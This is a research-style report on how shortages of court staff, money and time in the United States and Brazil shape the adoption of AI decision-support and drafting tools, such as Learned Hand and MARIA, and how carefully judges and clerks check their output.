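# How resource constraints shape human oversight of AI decision-support tools in courts

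## Courts, AI tools and the people who check them

Human oversight of AI in courts means that a judge or court employee checks the software's output before the court acts on it. Decision-support tools supply a score, summary, recommendation or draft ruling, and a person still makes the decision. Many courts have more cases than their judges and staff can review carefully, and vendors and some court leaders present these tools as a way to ease the workload.

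A resource constraint here is a shortage of money, staff, time or technical skill relative to a court's caseload. Do such shortages lead courts to adopt AI tools, and do they weaken the human checking meant to catch the tools' mistakes?

A court's reason for adopting an AI tool does not determine how well it checks the tool's output. A court that cannot fill its vacancies might buy a summarising tool and use the time saved to review its output carefully, while a court with ample staff might adopt the same tool out of curiosity and check it badly. Different shortages also have different effects. A court short of staff has a reason to want the software, a court short of money may be unable to buy it, and a court without technical staff may have nobody who can judge whether it works.

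### Who does the work and who pays for it

Court staff do much of the reading that comes before a judge's decision. A law clerk is a law graduate who works for a judge, sometimes for only a year or two. At the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a district judge generally has three full-time clerks and a magistrate judge has two, while the number of staff attorneys varies with the caseload. Clerks and staff attorneys research the law, review the case record, and write memoranda and proposed orders. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes a similar job at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where research attorneys read requests for judgment and check whether the papers meet the legal requirements.

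Criminal courts also rely on officers. In the American federal system, a pretrial services officer gathers and verifies information about a newly charged defendant's home, family, work, money, health and criminal record, then writes a report that recommends release or detention, according to U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Services*. U.S. Courts says probation officers write the reports that judges use at sentencing and supervise people in the community.

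Court administrators manage the budget, hire staff, sign contracts with vendors and help decide which software employees may use, but they rarely handle individual cases. The National Center for State Courts' *Guidance for implementing AI in courts* addresses both administrators and judges on oversight, and advises courts to assume that AI output may contain errors.

An officer or a clerk may therefore handle a tool's output before the judge does. This gives the court two chances to catch a mistake, but it also allows each person to assume that the other one checked.

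Courts usually depend on other bodies for their money. In California, the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, proposes a budget, and the governor and legislature decide it. According to California Courts' *California's Judicial Branch Budget Process*, the council then divides the trial courts' share by workload, with a traffic infraction counting for much less than a complex felony. The formula averages filings over three years, so a sudden surge raises a court's allocation only gradually. Each court decides how to spend what it receives and may have to choose between a clerk's salary and a software licence.

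Michigan relies on local government instead. *State Court Funding* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026) reports that counties and cities provide 59% of the roughly $1.2 billion that the state's trial courts cost each year, mostly from property taxes. Courts in poorer areas may have fewer staff, and some struggle to open five days a week. The Kentucky Court of Justice put its shortfall for fiscal year 2026 at about $13.5 million, on an appropriation of $327.7 million for court operations. It had covered past shortfalls partly with "vacancy credits", the savings from posts that are vacant during hiring and turnover, which makes it hard to tell a shortage of money from a shortage of staff.

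### Three kinds of tool

Risk assessment instruments such as the federal Pretrial Risk Assessment produce a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, be rearrested or break the conditions of release. The federal instrument draws on data from hundreds of thousands of past cases, and its inputs include criminal history, education, employment, home ownership, citizenship and substance use. An officer combines the score with professional judgement before making a recommendation to the judge.

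These instruments are AI only in a loose sense. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, found that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Their predictions are informative but often wrong. One systematic review it covers examined six pretrial instruments and reported "area under the curve" values between 0.64 and 0.73. This is the probability that an instrument ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail as higher risk than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect instrument 1.

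The Default Assistant, a document-review tool that Worledge and colleagues built with the Los Angeles court, is designed for default judgments, which a claimant wins because the defendant did not respond. It checks a debt-collection file, about 55 pages long on average, against seven legal requirements. It marks each requirement as satisfied or not satisfied and provides quotations or tables that a reader can trace to the page in the file. Summarising tools also review files, but in a less structured way.

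A law clerk might upload both sides' briefs to a drafting tool and ask for a first version of an order. These tools use generative AI, which writes new text and can invent facts or citations. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the AI rules and guidance of the New York courts. Under their policy for judges and staff, general-purpose tools are unsuitable for legal writing and research because of the risk of invented content. An advisory committee of the same courts says a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment.

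The checker's job depends on the tool. Nobody can check on the day of the hearing whether a risk score is right, because the outcome has not happened yet, so an officer can only verify the inputs and weigh facts that the instrument leaves out. When a tool extracts a finding from a case file, a reader can compare the finding with the file. A person reviewing a draft order must check every citation and consider what the draft omits.

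### Checking one case and checking the system

In case-level review, a person checks the tool's output in a case before acting on it. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, describes judges as choosing whether to override, disregard or defer to each output. The time this takes grows with the caseload. Three extra minutes on each of 10,000 files a year adds up to 500 hours.

Some mistakes take far longer than three minutes to find. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a made-up case or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from the draft. A clerk can catch a made-up case by searching for it, but nothing in the text points to a missing precedent. To find one, the clerk has to redo the research that the tool was meant to replace, which cancels the time saved.

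In system-level monitoring, an institution checks over time how accurate a tool is and how staff use it. Someone has to keep logs, draw a sample of cases, establish the right answer in each, compare it with the tool's output, and repeat the process when the vendor changes the model or the law changes. Much of that effort is the same for a small court as for a large one, so monitoring takes more work per case where caseloads are small. Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, counts continuous monitoring of legal AI as a significant financial burden (Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*).

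New York's court system has rules for AI but little monitoring. Its technology division approves AI products as technologically safe to use, but approval does not mean that a product suits a particular legal task. Members of the advisory committee serve in addition to their regular duties. Williams considers this arrangement adequate for issuing guidance but not for producing evidence about error rates.

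The two kinds of checking depend on each other. A research attorney reviewing one file cannot see that a tool overlooks one expired debt in ten. Monitoring can reveal the pattern, though perhaps only after the court has issued wrong orders. Once a court knows where a tool tends to fail, its staff can spend their few minutes checking for those errors. Banks concludes that oversight is too big a task for the judges who use the tools to handle alone, and *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues for dedicated oversight bodies. These bodies would take some of the work from judges, but they would need their own staff.

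### Reliance, over-reliance and automation bias

Research on people and machines treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour of going along with an output. Williams describes appropriate reliance in terms of how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

Suppose a tool is right on 95 files out of 100 and a clerk accepts every recommendation. If she would have decided only 88 files correctly by herself, the tool has improved her work by seven files. But she has also accepted five wrong recommendations, and she over-relied on the tool in any of those files that she would have decided correctly without it. Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance this way, by checking how people without the tool had judged the cases in which its recommendation was wrong.

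Frequent agreement with a tool is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance, because a careful reviewer will also agree with an accurate tool most of the time. Her trust is reasonable as long as she has grounds to think the tool is accurate on the task at hand. People can also make the opposite mistake, called "algorithm aversion", and reject good advice because they have seen the machine err.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* traces the widely used definition to 1996, when Mosier and Skitka described people who treat automated cues as a substitute for an attentive search for information. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which a person fails to consult readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form,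 in which the person sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They cite a 1992 flight-simulator study of an engine fire in which 75% of pilots with a faulty automated checklist shut down the engine that was not burning, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski and colleagues allow that, under their definition, errors due to an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias, because the person had no fair chance to check the output. An attorney who approves a recommendation after two minutes, with forty more files waiting, may not trust the software too much. The cause makes no difference to the person who receives the wrong order, but it does affect the remedy. Training might help someone who trusts the software too much, while an attorney with no time needs fewer files.

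Courts that have an AI tool do not necessarily over-rely on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk scores and that the available studies do not suggest over-reliance. But those studies concern scores, and a judge who readily discounts a score may treat a fluent AI-written draft differently.

### What would show that shortage weakened checking

A poor record in one overworked court is weak evidence that overwork is the cause, since the tool may be bad, the cases hard or the staff new. Stronger evidence requires at least a comparison of the same court before and after it lost staff, or of similar courts with different workloads.

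The comparison also needs a measure of how thoroughly reviewers check the tool's outputs. The most direct is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers caught, though minutes per file and logs of whether a reviewer opened the source page are also useful. Acceptance rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret because, as Williams points out, a high rate may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Paperwork is an even poorer guide. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies this duty as one that traditional compliance tests, such as checklists, cannot easily address.

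Measuring a tool's effect on oversight also requires a baseline of how well people checked before the tool was introduced. Human reviewers miss errors even when no AI is involved, as the Los Angeles audit of past debt judgments found. Without a baseline, an existing failing can be mistaken for an effect of the new software.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi frame the effect of a tool as the difference between decisions by a human alone and decisions by a human with the machine's advice. Shortage adds a second dimension. Let *E* be the share of cases that end in a wrong decision, with the same tool and similar cases throughout:

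- effect of the tool in a short-staffed court = *E*(tool, short) − *E*(no tool, short)
- effect of the tool in a well-staffed court = *E*(tool, ample) − *E*(no tool, ample)

If the figure for the short-staffed court is higher, the shortage has made the tool riskier, beyond the harm it does to any kind of review. A study that lacks one of the four terms cannot rule out a rival explanation.

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports interviews with 17 public defence professionals in the United States, who work for defendants rather than courts. The interviews found that cost, office norms, confidentiality risks and unsatisfactory tools held back adoption of AI. Interviews are good for learning such reasons, which a count of software licences would not reveal. But a sample of 17 is too small to establish how common each reason is, and few people can report accurately on their own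 lapses of attention.

In a survey that Williams cites, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded said they used at least one AI tool. This result describes only those who replied, and it does not show whether they used AI because of their workload or how thoroughly they checked its output.

In an audit, trained readers re-examine a sample of finished cases without the usual time pressure and count the errors. This gives an error rate from real court work but does not show what caused the errors. Two audits, one before and one after a staffing cut or the arrival of a tool, would come closer to identifying a cause, though other things may have changed in between. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk tools, in which more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

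Experiments deal with that problem by assigning people or cases at random. A researcher can vary the tool, the number of minutes or both, and attribute the difference in errors to what changed. But many laboratory studies are less realistic because they use lay volunteers, who see tidy information instead of a real case file. Trials in working courts are rare. The first randomised field trial of a risk score, with a sample of 1,891, found that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time and that their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. The researchers varied whether the judge received the score, not how many cases the judge had to hear, so the result doesn't show how workload affects oversight.

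## United States: staff shortages that both encourage and delay AI

In surveys, most judges and employees of American state courts say their court is short of staff, but few say it routinely uses AI. The main figures come from an annual survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). Thomson Reuters sells AI research tools to courts, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) surveyed 443 judges and court employees online in March and April of that year. It found that 68% said their court had been short of staff in the past year, and 61% expected shortages in the year ahead. Only about half said they had enough time for their work, including just 12% of those working more than 50 hours a week.

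Respondents expected AI to save them nearly three hours a week within a year and almost nine within five years. Yet 70% said their court did not allow employees to use AI tools for court business, and 75% said it had provided no AI training. For the coming year, 22% reported an increase in their court's technology budget, 30% a cut and 30% no change. The budget question did not cover other court spending.

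The Thomson Reuters Institute published the current edition, *Staffing, Operations & Technology*, in August 2026. It combines focus groups with a much smaller survey.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 443 | 116 |
| Court was short of staff in the past year | 68% | 59% |
| Court provides AI training | 25% | 39% |
| Court already uses AI | 17% (generative AI) | just over 10% (AI tools built into operations or workflows) |
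| Court plans to adopt AI within 12 months | 17% | 17% |

With only 116 respondents in 2026, the fall in reported staff shortages could be chance. The rise in training is less likely to be. The figures for current use come from different survey questions, so they do not show a decline. But if the courts of the 17% who reported plans in 2025 had carried them out, use should have risen visibly by 2026, and the figures show no such rise.

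Rising caseloads alone do not explain the strain on courts. NCSC data show that state caseloads fell by 27% between 2012 and 2024 and remain below pre-pandemic levels. Yet half of the respondents in 2026 said their caseload had grown in the past two years, and more than half said the issues had become more complex.

### Why a shortage works in both directions

Joseph Zayas, the chief administrative judge of New York's courts, sees AI as a way to fill posts for which he cannot find people. *Courts grapple with AI revolution amid staffing crisis* (Runyon, 2025) quotes him as saying of transcription and translation that "there's just not enough people for us to hire". A judge in the 2026 survey had lost a clerk for lack of funding and now used AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare the material with case law, so the tools had replaced the person who might have checked their output.

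Adopting a tool properly also takes staff, who have to compare products, agree with the vendor on how it will handle confidential files, test the software on old cases, write rules for its use and train colleagues. Runyon lists small technology budgets, dependence on outside IT support and the need for private, secure systems among the barriers. NCSC's *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment* reports that 25% of respondents to the 2026 survey said their court's resources other than staff had shrunk over two years, while 15% said they had grown. Only 13% said their court had assessed the quality of its data for AI.

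Courts are also losing experienced staff. David Slayton, who runs the Los Angeles court's administration, told the same webinar that employees with 35 to 45 years of service were retiring and taking their knowledge with them. These employees are well placed to notice when a plausible summary has left out something important. In NCSC's *Preparing for future workforce needs*, Slayton describes court resources as consistently stretched thin, but adds that probably no court thinks it has too much money or too little work. That is a reason for some caution about surveys that ask courts whether they are short of staff.

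Few court employees name money as the main problem with AI. In 2026, two-thirds cited data security and AI errors as barriers to adoption, and about half cited lack of training, bias and over-reliance. In 2025, fewer than 1% chose the money and time that AI requires as their greatest worry, but the question was about AI's harmful consequences, not barriers to adoption. Security and accuracy also depend partly on resources, since a court with its own technical staff can test a product and negotiate a secure contract. A well-funded court might still refuse the same product out of caution, and the surveys cannot distinguish caution from a lack of resources.

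NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in 10 states, held in October and November 2025. The project sought out early adopters, and all 13 used generative AI in some way, so the interviews better explain why some judges use AI than why others do not. The judges named saving time as the greatest benefit and insisted that judges must make the decisions. Several treated the software like an intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

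That habit makes checking easy, because a judge who knows the answer can recognise a wrong one. It also limits how much time AI saves, because an overworked judge loses the most time on unfamiliar law, where mistakes are hardest to spot.

### What federal judges reported

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with a more careful sample, led by researchers at Northwestern University. They listed 1,738 federal judges, divided them into bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and picked about 29% of each group at random, 502 judges in all. In December 2025 they emailed these judges a five-minute questionnaire, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Response rates ranged from 11.8% among appeals judges to 33.7% among bankruptcy judges.

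This survey is the source of the finding Williams cites, that more than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used one. Even the 60% may exaggerate AI's role. When asked later what they used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work, including 15 judges who had just reported using a tool. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Just 1.8% used AI to draft documents that the court files in a case.

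For a question that splits the judges evenly, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, which covers only random sampling error. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to reply, or judges who use it quietly may have preferred not to. The researchers say they cannot tell which effect was larger.

The researchers did not ask about caseload or vacancies, but they found a moderate association between judges' use of AI in private life and their use of it at work (Cramér's V of 0.355, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). A judge's familiarity with AI may therefore matter as well as caseload.

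In the written comments, heavy workloads made some judges want AI and made another worry about it. Some judges wanted help with long transcripts and handwritten filings but had no approved tool. One described the approved tools in the federal judiciary as "basically nil", and another was waiting for a pilot in other districts to finish. A judge with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time was "somewhat concerned" about AI because the caseload left little time to catch its errors. This judge doubted that chambers would notice invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing side pointed them out.

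Training was also limited. Of the judges who answered the question about it, 45.5% said court administrators had offered none and 15.7% were not sure. About three in four of those who recalled an offer had attended, which suggests that a lack of offers kept judges from training more than a lack of interest did.

### The Learned Hand pilots

Learned Hand is a start-up whose software summarises motions, writes research memos and drafts tentative rulings, using language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which also helped develop the debt-review tool, began testing Learned Hand's software with half a dozen civil judges in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). The pilot runs into early 2027.

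The courts hold the contracts themselves. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) puts the Los Angeles contract at roughly $314,000, or about $52,000 for each of six judges, although the contract also includes plans to test the tool in criminal, family and probate divisions. Under a $10,000 agreement in Riverside County, attorneys in civil and probate cases use the software to draft research memos. The money probably comes from the same allocation as staff salaries.

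Los Angeles officials said the tool would help with basic judicial tasks and clear backlogs. Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, goes further, arguing that hiring cannot keep pace with the growth in filings, so every judge and staff attorney needs an AI clerk. He is selling the product, and the pilots do not test his claim because they do not compare the software with extra staff. In an interview for Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Christopher Patterson, chief judge of Florida's 14th Circuit, also linked his court's trial of AI tools to rising filings. Some judges and administrators told Wu that the time saved matters most for judges without a team of clerks.

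The Los Angeles court requires judges to review and edit any draft before adopting it. Klapper says the software checks each sentence of a draft against its sources and links to them so that a judge can check too. One Los Angeles judge outside the pilot doubted that this would be enough, because a judge who sees a draft before forming a view will measure everything afterwards against it. Careful citation checks would not remove that influence. A judge could reduce it by deciding first and then asking for a draft, as the judges Wu interviewed said they do, but this saves time only on writing, not on deciding.

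A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing used motions that judges had already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. With old motions, the software's answer can be compared with the judge's, and a mistake harms nobody. But this testing takes judges' time away from other cases. Los Angeles and Riverside, which are among California's largest courts, can spare a few people for it, but a court with three judges may not be able to. Even in these large courts, the public has little information about the testing. As of May 2026, the company had not published its accuracy and bias results, and Los Angeles officials would not describe in detail how they would decide whether the tool was safe for criminal and family cases.

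### AI-written filings add to the workload

People without lawyers can now produce legal documents in minutes, and someone at the court has to read them. A Washington state judge told Law360, a legal news service, that a self-represented litigant who might once have filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes.

Self-represented cases have increased in federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed records of about 4.6 million civil cases, excluding prisoner filings. Self-represented cases made up around 11% of filings for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The annual number of self-represented cases averaged 23,210 between 2005 and 2022, then reached 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The 2026 count had reached 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

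Each case also generates more docket entries, which record every motion, response, order and hearing. Shah and Levy counted the entries in the first 180 days of a case. By the second quarter of 2025 the average self-represented case had 23.3, up from 16.9 before generative AI. Combined with the larger number of cases, this raised total entries per court by 158%. The cases took about as long to resolve as before, so courts were handling more activity in the same time.

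AI's contribution to this growth is far less certain. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written passages in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) applied a different measure of writing style to complaints from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and other statutory cases. Excluding complaints on standard forms, this method flagged 13.9% of those written since generative AI became widespread, after subtracting the rate of false alarms in older complaints.

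These shares are too small to account for the whole increase. Filings above the old average made up 44% of all self-represented filings in 2025, while the two methods flagged between 14% and 18% of complaints. The samples and periods differ, so the comparison is rough. Detectors would miss a plaintiff who took advice from a chatbot and then wrote the complaint unaided. But some people whose complaints contain AI text would have sued anyway.

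Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes. Household debt rose after the pandemic, and people who fall behind are sued and cannot afford lawyers. In 2025 federal agencies also cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left individuals to bring their own cases. The critique adds that AI detectors are unreliable, especially on types of text they have not been tested on.

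The debt explanation fits the federal data poorly. If debt were driving the growth, there should be more self-represented defendants, but their number fell slightly, while cases with self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167. Weaker enforcement would lead to more plaintiffs and may have contributed to the large jump in 2025, but it came too late to explain the rise in 2024. Shah and Levy do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Everyone gained access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group of courts without AI to compare. They base their case on the timing, the long stability beforehand, and the concentration of the increase in simpler types of case, where drafting a complaint is most of the work. On this evidence, AI probably contributed to the growth, but its share is unknown.

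Judges also disagree about the effect. Renée Marie Bumb, chief judge of the federal district court in New Jersey, told Law360 that self-represented filings there rose by more than 80% between 2024 and the first 11 months of 2026, while the numbers of judges and staff stayed the same. She has no doubt that AI contributed. In Washington, D.C., such filings have doubled since 2019, but Chief Judge James Boasberg had not noticed a significant increase on his docket and found that AI made some filings longer but more coherent.

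State courts hear most American cases, and the evidence there is weaker. Civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, but they were already recovering from the pandemic, and contract disputes drove the increase. NCSC's *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?* points out that AI makes filing easier for debt collectors as well as for people without lawyers. In the 2026 state survey, which recorded impressions rather than counts, almost two-thirds of respondents said they were seeing more AI-written filings from self-represented litigants.

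### Does adoption follow shortage?

In the 2025 survey, staff shortages were more common in state courts than in county and municipal courts (71% against 56%), and so was permission to use AI (34% against 17%). That fits the idea that shortages encourage adoption, but the state respondents also worked in much larger courts, with a median of 30 judges against 8, and larger courts are more likely to have technical staff. The figures on lack of time point the other way, since 53% of county and municipal respondents said they did not have enough, against 46% in state courts. A direct test would compare AI use in short-staffed and fully staffed courts, which the published survey results do not do.

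A staff shortage alone is not enough to make a court adopt AI. In 2026 nearly six in ten respondents reported too few staff, while about one in ten said their court had built AI into its operations. Courts with pilots give workload as the reason, which is believable, but many courts under similar pressure have bought no AI tools. Whether a short-staffed court turns to AI seems to depend on whether it has money, technical help and a leader willing to run a trial.

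Adopting AI could also affect staffing later. The National Association for Court Management (NACM, 2026) expects that legislatures and other funders may soon ask whether AI lets courts do more with fewer resources. If funders cut jobs based on time savings that courts have only predicted, courts will have fewer people to check the software.

Individual judges and employees have meanwhile adopted AI faster than their courts have. A large majority of respondents to the 2026 survey used AI in their work, mostly through public services such as ChatGPT. About a quarter of the federal judges who described their chambers' rules to Jaitley and colleagues had no official AI policy, and some did not know whether their clerks used AI. Two federal judges had to correct filings in 2025 after a clerk and an intern used it. Because a free chatbot needs no budget request or contract, an overworked clerk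 can use one even when the court cannot afford to buy an AI tool. The court then has no record of what the clerk asked or accepted, and cannot monitor how often the answers are wrong.

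## Brazil: AI adopted to reduce a national backlog

Brazilian courts have adopted AI more widely than American ones, with encouragement from a national body. Brazilian judges and researchers usually give the backlog as the reason. Brazil's courts had 75.5 million pending cases at the end of 2025, according to the annual count by the National Council of Justice (CNJ in Portuguese), reported in Estado de Minas' *Judiciário tem 75,5 milhões de processos pendentes* (2026). The total includes 16.4 million cases on hold, for example while a higher court decides the same legal question or the police search for a convicted fugitive. The figures for 2024 come from the CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025).

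| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pending at the end of the year | 80.6 million | 75.5 million |
| New cases | 39.4 million | 40.9 million |
| Closed cases | 44.8 million | 45.2 million |
| Cost of the courts | R$146.5 billion (1.2% of GDP) | R$164.6 billion (1.3% of GDP) |

Estado de Minas reports that pending cases fell by 3.5 million during 2025, but the two published totals differ by 5.1 million, so the CNJ has evidently lowered its count for the end of 2024 to about 79 million. Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) also uses 79 million, or roughly one pending case for every 2.5 citizens.

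The CNJ oversees the administration of the courts and makes policy for them. *Courting AI* (2026), a book chapter, explains that the chief justice of the Supreme Court presides over the council. In 2020 the CNJ began a programme to make courts faster and more productive through technology, including AI. It also runs Sinapses, a platform where courts register and share their AI systems. A Brazilian court may therefore be able to adopt a tool that another court has built, instead of having to find and buy its own software as an American court usually does.

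Counts of these tools vary because some include unfinished projects. At least 66 systems were in operation in 2023, according to The Brazilian Report's *More than half of Brazilian courts use AI tools* (2023). In 2025, Itabira Online counted 63 systems in use in 62 courts. Most grouped similar cases or sorted documents, and just over a dozen projects dealt with drafting. The Sinapses register lists 147 systems, according to Burgos's master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2026).

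Portulans Institute traces the spread of AI to an overwhelmed judiciary. In Guthrie's *Brazil's Overwhelmed Judiciary, Desperate for Help, Turns to Artificial Intelligence*, Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge in Rio de Janeiro, called the backlog "a desperate situation" and said she did not want to restrict what might come to the courts. Such statements are good evidence of motive, but countries with large backlogs do not all make the same choice. India had 50.3 million pending cases in mid-2023 and has set tighter limits on AI. Brazil also had the means to adopt AI, since software could read its case files. Even before 2025, parties filed 99.4% of new cases electronically, according to Estado de Minas' *Recorde de processos expõe limites da Justiça digital* (2026).

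### Expensive courts with too few judges

Brazil spent 1.3% of GDP on its courts in 2022, against a world average of 0.3%, according to a National Treasury comparison of 50 countries reported in BSB Capital's *Brasil gasta R$ 141,7 bi para cobrir despesas da Justiça*. Of the countries compared, only El Salvador spent a larger share. Almost 80% of Brazil's spending went on staff.

Brazil has few judges for its number of lawsuits. In the CNJ's comparison with Europe, Brazil had 18.55 new cases per 100 inhabitants, against 4.44 in Europe, and nine judges per 100,000 inhabitants, against 18. Each Brazilian judge therefore received 2,103 new cases a year, while a European judge received 249. The comparison is rough, because countries differ in what they send to court and Brazil's total includes millions of suits to collect unpaid taxes. But within Brazil, too, new cases have grown far faster than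 the number of judges, rising by 61% between 2009 and 2025, according to Correio Braziliense's *Muitos processos para poucos juízes* (2026).

At the end of 2024, Brazil's courts employed 278,826 staff for 18,748 judges, or about 15 per judge, though many of the staff work in registries and administration. The scarcest resource is therefore the judges' own time, and a rule requiring them to review AI output uses that time. The average judge closed 2,389 cases in 2024. Over 220 eight-hour working days, that is about 11 cases a day, or 44 minutes per case, including hearings and all other work. Many closures are routine and take far less time, but a tool that helps staff prepare more drafts does not give judges more time to read them.

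### MARIA turns clerks into editors

The Supreme Court launched MARIA, its first generative AI tool, in December 2024. The name abbreviates the Portuguese for "support module for writing with artificial intelligence". *Prestação de Contas da Gestão* (2025), a management report by the Supreme Court and the National Council of Justice, lists three initial functions. MARIA drafts headnotes, drafts reports summarising appeals, and makes a first analysis of complaints that a lower court has disregarded the Supreme Court's authority. At the launch, the court said MARIA was meant to assist staff, not replace them, according to MercoPress' *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool* (2024).

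A clerk writing a report unaided reads the papers, decides which facts and arguments matter, and sets them out for the justice. With MARIA, the clerk starts from a suggested report and has to check it for errors. The clerk will notice an omitted argument or a missing precedent only by reading the papers, so the time saved depends on how much of the file the clerk skips.

Burgos gives a detailed account of how MARIA produces a headnote, the official summary of a judgment, based partly on an interview in October 2025 with a member of staff responsible for the system:

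1. A justice writes the opinion that decides the case.
2. MARIA sends the opinion and some catalogue data to Google's Gemini model, with fixed instructions that are the same for every type of case and every justice.
3. Gemini returns a draft in the CNJ's standard format, with the facts, the legal question, the reasons, the ruling, and the main laws and precedents cited.
4. A clerk checks the draft against the opinion, then cuts and corrects it.
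5. The justice approves the headnote, which accompanies the published judgment.

MARIA has no chat function, so the clerk cannot use it to ask about a draft. Staff report faults to the technology department, which adjusts the instructions. MARIA does not learn automatically from their corrections.

The developers made the drafts long because they reasoned that a reviewer can delete unnecessary material more easily than supply what is missing. Longer drafts reduce the risk of the omissions that Williams describes but cannot eliminate it, because MARIA drafts each headnote from the opinion alone. If a relevant fact appears only in the separate report on the case, the clerk has to add it.

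Burgos tested MARIA on 17 constitutional cases from late 2024 that already had human-written headnotes. He used MARIA to generate new headnotes in the court's test environment and judged both versions against the opinions on ten criteria. MARIA's headnotes were about as faithful to the opinions as the human-written ones, and sometimes MARIA's was the better of the two. One of its 17 headnotes contained an invented fact. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate is wide, from about 0.1% to 29%.

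MARIA's recurring weaknesses were more in communication than in accuracy. It also produced different headnotes for two cases with identical opinions, and it formulated theses, the general rules that a judgment lays down for later cases, without being asked. A clerk therefore has to check that the justices adopted the rule in the draft. An unnoticed mistake can spread because lawyers often cite the headnote instead of the full judgment.

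Burgos examined the drafts before any human review, so his results measure the quality of the tool's drafts, not how well clerks correct them. The technology department tracks response times, failed generations and text quality, but not how well clerks correct the drafts or whether the headnotes are legally adequate. It could start with little effort by comparing MARIA's drafts with the published versions, which would show auditors where clerks change little.

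Headnotes are also the safest of MARIA's three tasks, because the justice has already decided the case. Reports and first analyses of complaints come before the decision, when a missing argument can affect who wins. For complaints, MARIA also retrieves precedents, so it influences which facts and law the justice sees first. The Los Angeles judge's concern about reading a draft before forming a view applies more strongly here. The good results for headnotes do not show that MARIA performs well on the other two tasks.

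### What judges and IT managers reported

*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (Silva, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) draws on about twelve and a half hours of interviews with 16 judges and IT managers outside the Supreme Court, in federal, state, labour and superior courts. The study came out in February 2026, but it documents what the researchers call an early phase of adoption, and its subtitle refers to "historical evidence". Interviewees said AI was used mainly to screen new cases and handle tax enforcement, which suggests that most of the interviews reflect the tools in use before generative drafting spread.

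The researchers sorted the answers into five dimensions: environment, reliability, autonomy, technics and results. They then built an effectiveness index with a maximum of 100, which weights the dimensions equally and awards points for the features present in each court. Three courts had a medium score, ten scored lower, and three showed no effectiveness.

These scores do not measure hours saved or errors avoided. There were 16 interviews for 16 scored courts, so a court's score may also depend on what one person knew or chose to mention. Many tools were still being piloted or in early implementation, so a low score may mean that a tool was new. But judges and IT managers have some reason to present their own projects favorably, which makes the poor results harder to dismiss.

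None of the courts had a fully autonomous system; the tools made suggestions, and judges made the final decisions. The interviews do not show how carefully judges considered those suggestions. Courts also measured efficiency gains unevenly, and a court that does not know how much time a tool saves cannot tell whether the tool leaves enough time to check its suggestions.

### Why courts closed more cases

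The number of closed cases rose by almost 20% in 2024, to 44.8 million. Almost all of that increase came before MARIA's launch, and closures grew by only about 1% in 2025, MARIA's first full year. MARIA serves one court, so it could not have changed the national total much. Other courts had AI tools in 2024, but a change in the rules on tax enforcement is a more convincing explanation for that year's increase.

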